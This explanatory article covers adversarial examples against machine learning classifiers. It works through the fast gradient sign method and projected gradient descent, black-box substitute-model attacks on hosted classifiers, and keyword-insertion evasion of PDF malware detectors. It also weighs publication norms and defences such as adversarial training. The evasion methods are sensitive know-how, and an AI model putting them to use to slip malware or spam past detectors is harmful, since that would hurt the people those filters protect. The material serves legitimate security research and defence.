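# Adversarial examples as dual-use machine learning research

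## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The best-known kind is an altered photograph. The attacker takes an image that a program labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the program gives it a different label. Sounds, emails and computer files can be adversarial examples too. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens them to optical illusions for machines, and gives the example of a stop sign altered with stickers or paint so that a self-driving car would mistake it for a yield sign.

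Research on adversarial examples is dual-use, meaning that people can put its results directly to both beneficial and harmful ends. A developer who wants to know how a system behaves under attack has to attack it, and the same code works equally well for someone who wants to do harm. Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is and whether such work needs a security review before publication. Much of that disagreement is about what an attacker has to know and how far the attacker can alter the input.

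### Definition and early history

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier gets right and adds a perturbation, the change that turns it into an adversarial example. Experimenters limit the size of the perturbation, often with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel or feature. Without a limit, the attacker could change the input's correct label. If someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, for example, it becomes a yield sign, and a classifier that labels it as one has made no mistake. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

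The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses "adversarial example" only for an image that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a slight perturbation. Security researchers use the term more broadly. For example, a criminal who hides malicious code in a document doesn't need the document to look unchanged, as long as it still opens, runs the code and gets past the filter.

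An evasion attack uses an adversarial example against a model that is already trained and running. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes one attack of each kind on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari and his colleagues devised both. Their 2012 poisoning attack corrupted only the training set, and their 2013 evasion attack altered only the inputs to the trained classifier.

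Spam filters were an early target of evasion. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning filter to find words that, when added to a spam message, would get it past another filter. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers could defeat linear filters by inserting "good words". A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds them up, so enough innocent words will outweigh the suspicious ones.

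Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed that non-linear classifiers can also be evaded, though many researchers had hoped they would hold up better than linear ones. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared in conference proceedings in 2013. They attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's internal structure. An attacker cannot easily remove an object from a PDF without corrupting the file but can easily add new ones, so the researchers allowed their attack only to increase the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. The non-linear version took more effort but could also be evaded. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this line of work with first demonstrating that non-linear malware detectors are open to attack after training.

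Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the study of this problem to deep neural networks, many-layered models that had just begun to dominate image recognition, and introduced the name "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel stays within its valid range. Because no practical method solves this problem exactly for a deep network, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error with respect to the label l. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled each one an ostrich. The altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

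These changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Calculated perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy on another set of digits to zero.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives a different history, from the security side. It begins with older research on algorithms that predate deep learning and connects it to the later work on images. Both lines of research treat the attack as an optimisation problem and follow the gradient.

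### The gradient and the fast gradient sign method

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss. To do this it needs the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes when each adjustable quantity increases slightly and everything else stays the same.

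The attacker reverses this procedure by keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels of the image. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry in the gradient is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative. OpenAI describes the attack as finding the direction in "picture space" that makes the wrong class more probable, then moving the image slightly in that direction.

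Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single calculation. Write L(x) for the loss on image x, ∇L for its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η for the perturbation. For small changes the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient and η₁ to ηₙ the changes to the individual pixels. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than ε. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by the full ε. In either case the term contributes ε times the size of gᵢ. The whole perturbation is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient, and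 the adversarial example is

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it needs only one gradient, which backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes efficiently. The L-BFGS search needed many rounds of optimisation for every image.

In the best-known figure from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet, an image network, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labels the perturbation, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. After the researchers added the perturbation to the photograph at ε = 0.007, the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and many cameras and file formats would discard a change that small as rounding error.

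Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method on whole test sets, which give a better measure of how often it works than a single picture. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deeper and more accurate type of model, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Changes of this size are easy to see, but the researchers defend them because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

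### A worked example: why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives each pixel a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts this score into the probability that the image shows a cat. If a photograph of a cat scores 2, the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

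The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.03, darkening those with a weight of +0.1 and brightening those with a weight of −0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which by itself would make no visible difference to the output. Together, the 1,000 changes lower the score by 1,000 × 0.003 = 3, from 2 to −1, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

| Change to each pixel | Score | Probability of "cat" |
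|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | −1 | 0.27 |

A change of 0.03 is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The fast gradient sign method would produce this perturbation, because for a linear classifier the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel has the opposite sign to that pixel's weight.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 with equal probability, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net shift is 0.003 times the square root of 1,000, or roughly 0.09, compared with 3 for the attack. The attack would also be much weaker on a picture of only 100 pixels. It would lower the score by 0.3, and the probability of "cat" would still be 0.85.

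Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, if the weights have an average size of m and the input has n dimensions, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They confirmed this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25.

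They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Designers build these networks largely out of linear pieces, which are easier to train, and the proposal was that this makes the whole network behave too much like a straight line. The success of such a crude method on deep networks supports this idea, but later work has weakened it. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Communications of the ACM's *Learning Securely* also reports that three researchers at Berkeley found "boosted trees", a highly non-linear kind of model, to be highly vulnerable. The arithmetic of many small changes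 is exact for linear classifiers, but it is at best part of the explanation for deep networks, although the attack works on them regardless.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes the largest step that the budget allows. In a deep network the gradient may point somewhere else by the end of that step. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient before each:

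xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x. The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for the projection: after every step the attacker checks each pixel, and moves any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Pixels that have gone below black or above white also return to the nearest valid value. The attacker stops after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as the label changes. (The name speaks of descent although this version climbs the loss. An attacker who instead pushes down the score of the correct class goes downhill and arrives at much the same place.)

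Repeating the step gains nothing in the linear example. With α = 0.01, the first three steps take the score from 2 to 1, 0 and −1, as in the table, and the projection cancels any fourth step. On a curved loss surface, the new gradients let the attack change direction, so it can find adversarial examples that a single long step would miss. Each step requires its own gradient computation.

The procedure is close to the one Biggio and colleagues used on PDF files. Their algorithm takes a step down the gradient of the "malicious" score, measures the distance from the original file, and projects the result back if that distance exceeds a maximum. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling. For PDF files, the distance was the number of added keywords. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* notes that later researchers applied the same formulation to program files and images.

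Following a gradient can also fail. Biggio and colleagues found that their attack stalled on neural networks because, for most malicious files, the score was so flat that the gradient was close to zero and gave no direction to follow. This made the networks seem much more secure than the support vector machines. The researchers then added a second term to the objective that rewarded files for resembling legitimate ones, and the attack got past the flat regions. The apparent security had come from a weakness in the attack. The same can happen in any test of this kind, so a failed attack does not show that a model is secure.

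### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability

Every method described so far requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. A developer testing an in-house system normally has this knowledge, but an outsider rarely does and so has to make a black-box attack, either by sending inputs to the model and observing the outputs or by working on a substitute model.

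Substitutes work because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed immediately that some of the examples they computed for one network also misled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely separate images. The effect was uneven. Examples for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network of the same type 20.3% of the time, while examples for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time.

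Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer more systematically, again on handwritten digits. They split the training images into five separate groups, trained one model on each, and repeated this for five types of machine learning. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. A decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on which type of model they were made on. A deep neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38%.

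They then attacked two classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Both companies offered a service that automatically trained a model on a customer's data. The researchers uploaded the MNIST digits to each service and received classifiers that were about 92% accurate. After that, they acted as outsiders, sending images and recording only the labels that came back, although Amazon also provided confidence scores.

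The attack had three stages. First, the researchers had the remote classifier label 100 digit images and trained a poor initial substitute on the results. Second, they improved the substitute over several rounds. In each round, they used its gradient to create a variant of each image in the collection, changed in a direction to which the substitute's output was sensitive. They then had the remote classifier label the variants and retrained the substitute from scratch. Each round doubled the collection, from 100 images to 200, 400 and finally 800, which accounts for the 800 queries to each service. Third, they ran the fast gradient sign method on the finished substitute, with ε = 0.3, and sent the resulting 10,000 adversarial examples to the remote classifier.

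With a logistic regression model as the substitute, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. A neural network substitute did somewhat worse after 800 queries, with rates of 87.44% for Amazon and 84.50% for Google, but it reached 97.17% against Google after 6,400 queries. Amazon's rate was so high because its service used logistic regression, the type of model for which transfer had been strongest. The researchers learned this later from Amazon's documentation.

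Both targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had commissioned themselves on commercial platforms, not products that the public relied on. They already misclassified about 8% of ordinary digits. The budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, about forty times the ε of the panda picture. The experiment still showed that an attacker can succeed without the weights, the training data or even the type of the model, using a few hundred queries. Biggio and colleagues had found much the same with PDF files, where an attacker with 100 sample files to train a substitute did only slightly worse than one with perfect knowledge.

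Transfer also undermines an obvious defence, hiding the gradient. A company might release only the final label, not a probability, so that small changes to an input usually leave the output unchanged and an attacker cannot tell which way to change the input. OpenAI points out that the model still misclassifies the same inputs. An attacker can train a substitute model that has a usable gradient, find adversarial examples on it, and try them on the protected model.

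The reason adversarial examples transfer between models is less clear. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regression models that ended up with similar weights despite being trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. The weights determine the perturbation, so an attack on one model will also work on the other. For more complicated models, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons unknown, but cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that the vulnerability is a property of the data. On this view, datasets contain patterns that help predict the right label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Different models share the same weaknesses because they learn the same patterns.

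The same survey reports that untargeted examples transfer readily between large image models, but targeted ones rarely make another model produce the intended label. An attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised thus has an easier task than one who needs it to be classified as a particular other sign. The distinction disappears where there are just two classes, as in spam and malware detection, because the only wrong label is the one the attacker wants. Attacks also do not have to work every time, as Papernot told Communications of the ACM: "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough."

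### Threat models, dual use and disclosure

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues describe theirs in those three parts. In their black-box test on PDF files, the attacker wanted a malicious file to pass as legitimate, knew which features the detector counted and what type of classifier it was but not its weights, and could add keywords but not remove them. A success rate is meaningful only alongside its threat model. The 96% success rate against Amazon's classifier applies to an attacker who can submit hundreds of queries and alter every pixel by 0.3, and it can't be used to predict what someone could do with a sticker and a single attempt.

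"Dual use" has two senses. The older one, on which export controls are still based, describes goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. A pattern that conceals a vehicle from an image classifier would qualify, since an army could use it as camouflage. The second sense, which matters most for publication, describes work that can be both beneficial and misused, whoever uses it. The PDF attack is dual-use in this sense. Biggio and colleagues presented it as a way for designers to find weaknesses before an adversary exploits them, but a criminal could use the same algorithm to choose which keywords to add.

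Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected party about a flaw, and allowing time for a fix, before publishing it. Older texts call this "responsible disclosure". The practice comes from conventional computer security, where a flaw is usually in one product and its maker can repair it. It suits adversarial examples less well. When the same example works on models from different makers, a researcher may have to notify many parties, and there may be no fix to wait for.

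## The case for treating this research as a security matter before publication

Some researchers want a check earlier than coordinated disclosure, which starts when a researcher has already found a flaw and knows whom to tell. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) call this check pre-publication risk assessment. Researchers would judge what harm a result could do if it became widely known, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggest that adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, is one field that might need such assessment.

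### The 2018 proposals

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, including AI researchers, security specialists and policy scholars. They considered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They listed adversarial examples among the "novel unresolved vulnerabilities" of AI systems, along with data poisoning and flaws in the goals that designers give to autonomous systems. They distinguished these from traditional software flaws such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. A programmer can usually repair a buffer overflow by correcting the code, but there is no faulty line to correct when an image classifier misreads a perturbed stop sign.

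Brundage and colleagues write that if many robots run identical AI systems and receive the same input, one attack could make all of them fail at once. Human drivers don't share a weakness in this way. Other researchers reproduce many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, often using published source code. An attacker can therefore have a method almost as soon as defenders do, and defenders may need much longer to act on it.

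Besides risk assessment, they propose a confidential way to report flaws in AI systems, including inputs that fool the systems. They call these flaws "AI 0-days", after the security term for a software flaw that defenders have had zero days to prepare for because it is not yet public. They ask whom a researcher should notify, how much notice to give, and what the equivalent of a patch would be. They also raise the possibility of paying people who privately report AI flaws, and say a government or charity might pay if the vendor won't. They add that legislators might need to change the legal definition of hacking to cover adversarial examples.

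Most of this consists of questions for further research. The firm recommendation is the more general one that AI researchers should let possible misuse influence what they work on, and contact the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application. On publication, Brundage and colleagues point to existing practice in computer security, where researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit, and leading conferences mention such precautions in their submission criteria.

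The best argument for a check before publication is that researchers can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. Crootof (2019) makes this point about text generators and faked video in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, but it applies to any attack method. She also warns that applying this reasoning strictly would block a great deal of useful work, because nobody can rule out every future misuse.

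A second argument is that researchers otherwise have to judge their own work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, concludes that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks of suppression. That may well be right, but researchers build careers on publications, and an outside reviewer would have less at stake.

### Why the dual use is easy to see

Brundage and colleagues call AI as a whole "dual-use", in the same sense that human intelligence is. In 2017 OpenAI described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety", but this was a reason to work on them, not a claim about dual use. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) does use the phrase "dual use of adversarial examples", but it refers to their benefits, such as helping dissidents evade face detection. The argument that dual use is easier to see here than in other AI research therefore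 has to rest on the research itself. Four features of the research support it, though each has limits.

An adversarial example is, by definition, an input meant to cause an error. Explaining one requires mentioning a wrong output, whereas a researcher can describe a new translation program without mentioning misuse. It is therefore easy to see how someone could abuse the technique.

An adversarial example by definition causes a model to make an error, but that error does not necessarily harm a person. A spam filter's error hurts the person who receives the spam, while a surveillance camera's error may protect the person being filmed. Researchers also cause errors for reasons unrelated to security. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* mentions virtual adversarial training, which uses perturbations to help a model learn when only some of its training data has labels. As of 2018, it had performed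 best in a recent benchmark of such techniques. Other researchers have used adversarial examples to study human perception.

**The published method is itself the attack.** The fast gradient sign method is a single equation, and a programmer who has the model's weights can run it on an ordinary computer. Published methods in many other dual-use fields are much harder to use. Someone who reads how to synthesise a virus, for example, still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke thirteen published defences, acknowledges that someone might use its methodology against a deployed system and calls this possibility unavoidable.

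But a criminal needs more than the method. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, ask whether malicious actors are paying attention to a capability, what skills and resources they need to use it, and whether the return is high enough for them to keep using it. An attacker who has read the paper on the fast gradient sign method still has to get access to the target or build a substitute model, deliver the altered input, and gain something from the error. The attacker may also find that a simpler attack achieves the same result.

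Paul Scharre, a co-author of the 2018 report, said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that one reason to suppress a finding would be that it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. The fast gradient sign method is easy to reproduce, but the general idea behind it was not so difficult to discover, since Biggio's group and Szegedy's group both published papers on it in 2013. Withholding one of these papers would probably have delayed attackers very little. A working attack on a particular product, however, may take months to find and minutes to copy. Scharre's criterion therefore gives more reason to review specific attacks than general methods.

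Researchers who study adversarial examples can name the systems they attack. Papernot and colleagues, for example, attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. A reviewer can then ask who relies on the system and how a wrong output would harm them, and the researchers know whom to warn. A faster way to train neural networks has no identifiable victim, so a reviewer would have to guess at every possible use.

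Many papers on adversarial examples don't target a particular product. They report results on standard image collections like MNIST, on which nobody's safety depends. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) recommended that security papers use at least one real system to justify their definition of an adversarial example. Even when a paper does name a product, the same inputs may fool others that the researcher never tested, because adversarial examples can transfer between models. A reviewer who considered only the named product would underestimate the risk.

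Computer security already has terms and procedures for handling flaws. A security engineer can call an adversarial example a vulnerability, call the code that produces it an exploit, and ask about a patch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that existing disclosure procedures may be enough for adversarial examples found "in the wild", meaning outside the laboratory. Researchers who worry that a text generator will produce propaganda have no comparable procedure to follow.

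Machine learning researchers can adopt the vocabulary of computer security more easily than its procedures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that the field should learn from systems security, but finds many current security practices difficult to implement for machine learning or incompatible with it. Patching is an obvious difficulty, because retraining a classifier may stop one set of adversarial examples and leave others that work just as well. Brundage and colleagues themselves ask how developers should balance robustness against accuracy and the computation required. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns more generally that disclosure norms suited to one field may not suit AI.

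Even where dual use is obvious, researchers don't always discuss it or act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. Only 31 acknowledged that the work was dual-use. Of those 31, seven included a specific countermeasure, such as telling an affected party about a flaw, restricting access to the code, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Counting generic advice raises the figure to 16. Although these papers were not about adversarial examples, their omissions suggest that a formal review would catch things that authors leave out.

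### The contrast with voice synthesis

Brundage and colleagues chose a different technology, voice synthesis, as their example of a capability that may be too risky to publish in full. Voice synthesis systems learn to imitate a particular person from recordings, and the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to sell this as a service. A criminal could use it to impersonate a victim's colleague or relative, or to fabricate a politician's speech. Hagendorff (2019) reports in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that by the following year, fraudsters had used fake audio to mimic chief executives.

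Voice synthesis causes harm when someone misuses a useful product. The same program might read an audiobook in its author's voice or make a fraudulent telephone call, and in both cases it works as designed. The harm in the call comes from the caller's purpose and the listener's mistaken belief. A reviewer of a voice synthesis paper therefore has to predict what people will do with a working system, while a reviewer of an adversarial example already knows that a system will fail and has to find out where that failure would matter.

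The contrast is less sharp in practice because voice synthesis is also useful for security testing. Brundage and colleagues note that openness could help "white hat" testers, who attack an organisation's defences with its permission. A tester might phone employees in a manager's synthesised voice to see whether they hand over a password.

The more obvious dual use isn't necessarily the more dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues expect that protecting people from manipulation will be much harder than protecting computer systems from cyberattacks. A company can replace a weak classifier, but it can't change the hearing of people fooled by a synthetic voice. That may be a reason to be more cautious with voice synthesis than with most adversarial examples, even though its harmful use takes more explaining.

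Misusing an AI system and attacking one call for different safeguards. One option in the 2018 report is central access, in which customers use a system over the internet but never receive its code. A voice synthesis provider can then limit how fast people use the service and ban impersonation in its terms. Central access does much less to protect a classifier from adversarial examples, because an attacker can build a substitute model just by querying the classifier.

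### How much to publish

A review can recommend releasing only part of the work. Brundage and colleagues describe openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of what the researchers achieved, through pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a programmer still has to turn into a working program), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more the researchers share, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. Withholding material makes misuse harder, but it also slows other researchers and hinders legitimate uses.

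The scale might work as follows for a hypothetical attack on a commercial malware detector:

| What the researchers publish | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|
| A statement that added content can defeat the detector | Work out what to add and how to search for it |
| Pseudocode for the search | Write the program, tune it and obtain access to the detector |
| Source code, a trained substitute model and a tutorial | Run the program on a malicious file |

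The protection each step gives depends on the attack. Withholding code gives almost none for the fast gradient sign method, since the equation is already close to a complete program. It makes more difference when an attack has many stages or needs careful tuning. Researchers sometimes publish an algorithm without its hyperparameters, the settings they choose by hand, which may determine whether it works at all. A finished adversarial example, such as a file that already evades the detector, is even easier to misuse, because using it takes no knowledge of machine learning.

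Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision to publish into what to release, when, and to whom. The malware researchers could publish their general method at once, send the working files only to the detector's maker, and release the code some months later. Brundage and colleagues imagine an institution that would hold back a paper until safeguards were ready while recording who made the discovery first. Without such an arrangement, a researcher who delayed publication out of caution could lose credit to a rival who published sooner.

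### Forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, goes further than the 2018 proposals. He calls knowledge "forbidden" when people consider it too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. A society may forbid knowledge because of its content, the methods needed to obtain it (experiments on unwilling people, for example), or the consequences of its becoming public, and Hagendorff's argument concerns only the last of these.

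He assumes that some people will always have malicious intentions and will use whatever technology allows. He asks how large the potential harm is, how soon it could occur, how easily people can get hold of the knowledge, how much skill they need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. Ready-made software and manuals lower the skill required, a process he calls "deskilling", so amateurs may later be able to abuse a result that only experts could abuse when it first appeared. His scale of availability has eight grades, from a mere idea to a finished product. One of his examples is Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Its developers published pseudocode but withheld the full program to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies.

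Most of Hagendorff's cases involve synthetic media or software that infers private traits, such as a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. He lists "AI 0-days" among other sensitive areas but does not discuss adversarial examples specifically. Still, his argument that there may never be a patch for some knowledge fits them closely. He concludes that researchers have an ethical duty to refrain from research or publication in certain areas.

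Taken literally, this would be a poor rule for adversarial examples, because developers can't test a model against attacks that nobody has studied. Hagendorff comes to a milder conclusion, that the limits should apply to how researchers share their insights, not to legitimate research questions. Such a rule would let researchers keep finding attacks and restrict only who receives the working versions.

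He also answers the common objection that if one group holds back, another will publish anyway. He argues that moral behaviour is contagious, so other researchers will imitate those who show restraint. The studies he cites include work on the spread of solar panels and sustainable diets, which is weak evidence about scientists competing to publish first. He argues more convincingly that another group might make the same discovery, but that the likelihood varies from case to case. It was evidently high for the basic idea of evasion, which two groups published in the same year, but it may be low for an attack that depends on months of work on one product.

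Enforcement would be difficult even if researchers accepted the principle. Journal editors could ask for a delayed or staged release, but companies do much of their research outside the journals, and anyone can post a paper on a preprint server without thorough peer review. Hagendorff also expects some scientists to play down the risks of their work in order to publish it. Crootof warns that an organisation could instead exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a commercially valuable result to itself. Crootof suggests that researchers who withhold work explain publicly what their system can do and why they are withholding it. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* later made six recommendations for publishing new research responsibly.

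### Doubts within the 2018 report

Brundage and colleagues asked whether prepublication review would be premature before critical systems made wider use of AI and before anyone knew which research mattered most for security. The first reason for waiting soon weakened. By 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* described the rapid deployment of machine learning in systems critical to business and society. The second reason still holds as long as specialists disagree about how serious the threat is, because a reviewer who can't tell an important attack from one that works only in the laboratory will either approve everything or delay a good deal of harmless work.

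They also doubted how much secrecy could achieve. Restricting the spread of code might reduce the risk from less capable attackers, but it would probably not stop well-funded ones, who could steal the code. They warned against copying the export controls that governments once placed on cryptography. Those controls proved difficult to apply, and cryptography, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and can protect people as well as harm them.

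Their hardest question was whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure. Private disclosure would then be unnecessary, because a company that already assumes its classifier can be fooled learns nothing from a confidential letter saying so. This is a good reason to publish general findings freely, but a weaker one for publishing working attacks. A company may assume that criminals can evade its malware detector but not know which added keywords would do it, and most criminals won't know either until someone publishes the list.

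## The case for publishing attacks openly

Researchers who favour open publication argue that it is hard to know whether a defence works without public attacks to test it. Most defences come without a mathematical proof, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed, which means little if the attacks were weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an asymmetry in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If strong attacks are published, anyone can use them to check the designers' claims about a new defence. Otherwise, designers can test only against attacks they think of themselves, and may in good faith report a success that a better attack would have overturned.

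### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the defence with the best record, has an attack built into it. Developers make adversarial examples against a model, then train the model on them so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form in a paper for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

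Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training images x and their correct labels y:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of L(x, y; θ)

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

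The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem approximately, using the small steps of projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model to find a perturbation for each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It must find new perturbations after each update, because those that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With ten attack steps per batch, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

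For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, an attack with ε = 0.03 lowered the score from 2 to −1. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so the loss on this photograph would be 0.13 in ordinary training and 1.31 in adversarial training. Because the damage grows with the size of the weights, training can limit it by shrinking the weights on pixels that contribute little to the right answer. For a deep network, no such formula gives the worst perturbation, so the program has to search for it. If the search misses the worst perturbations, the model learns to resist only weaker ones.

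A strong general attack algorithm is the main component of adversarial training, the best defence, so withholding the algorithm would also deprive defenders of it. This complicates proposals for review before publication. The argument doesn't extend to finished attacks on particular products, because developers don't need those to run adversarial training.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

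Some defences pass a test because they disable the attack without correcting the model's errors. A model that releases only its final label is a crude example. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, did this by accident. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear because linearity was one proposed cause of adversarial examples.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The gradient measures how the model's output changes when the pixel rises very slightly, say to 0.661. The code stays the same, so the output does too, and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image never changes and the tester records that the model withstood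 the attack. But the attacker may change pixels by much more than 0.001. A pixel of 0.69 that rises by 0.03 gains a seventh one, and enough of these jumps across an image can still change the label.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not run on their network, so they wrote a special one. Under that attack, the network had 50% robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 0.031, or about eight brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but replaced its step function with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 0%, no better than for a network with no defence.

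The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The ramp attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combination did worse because its designers had trained it against their own, weaker attack.

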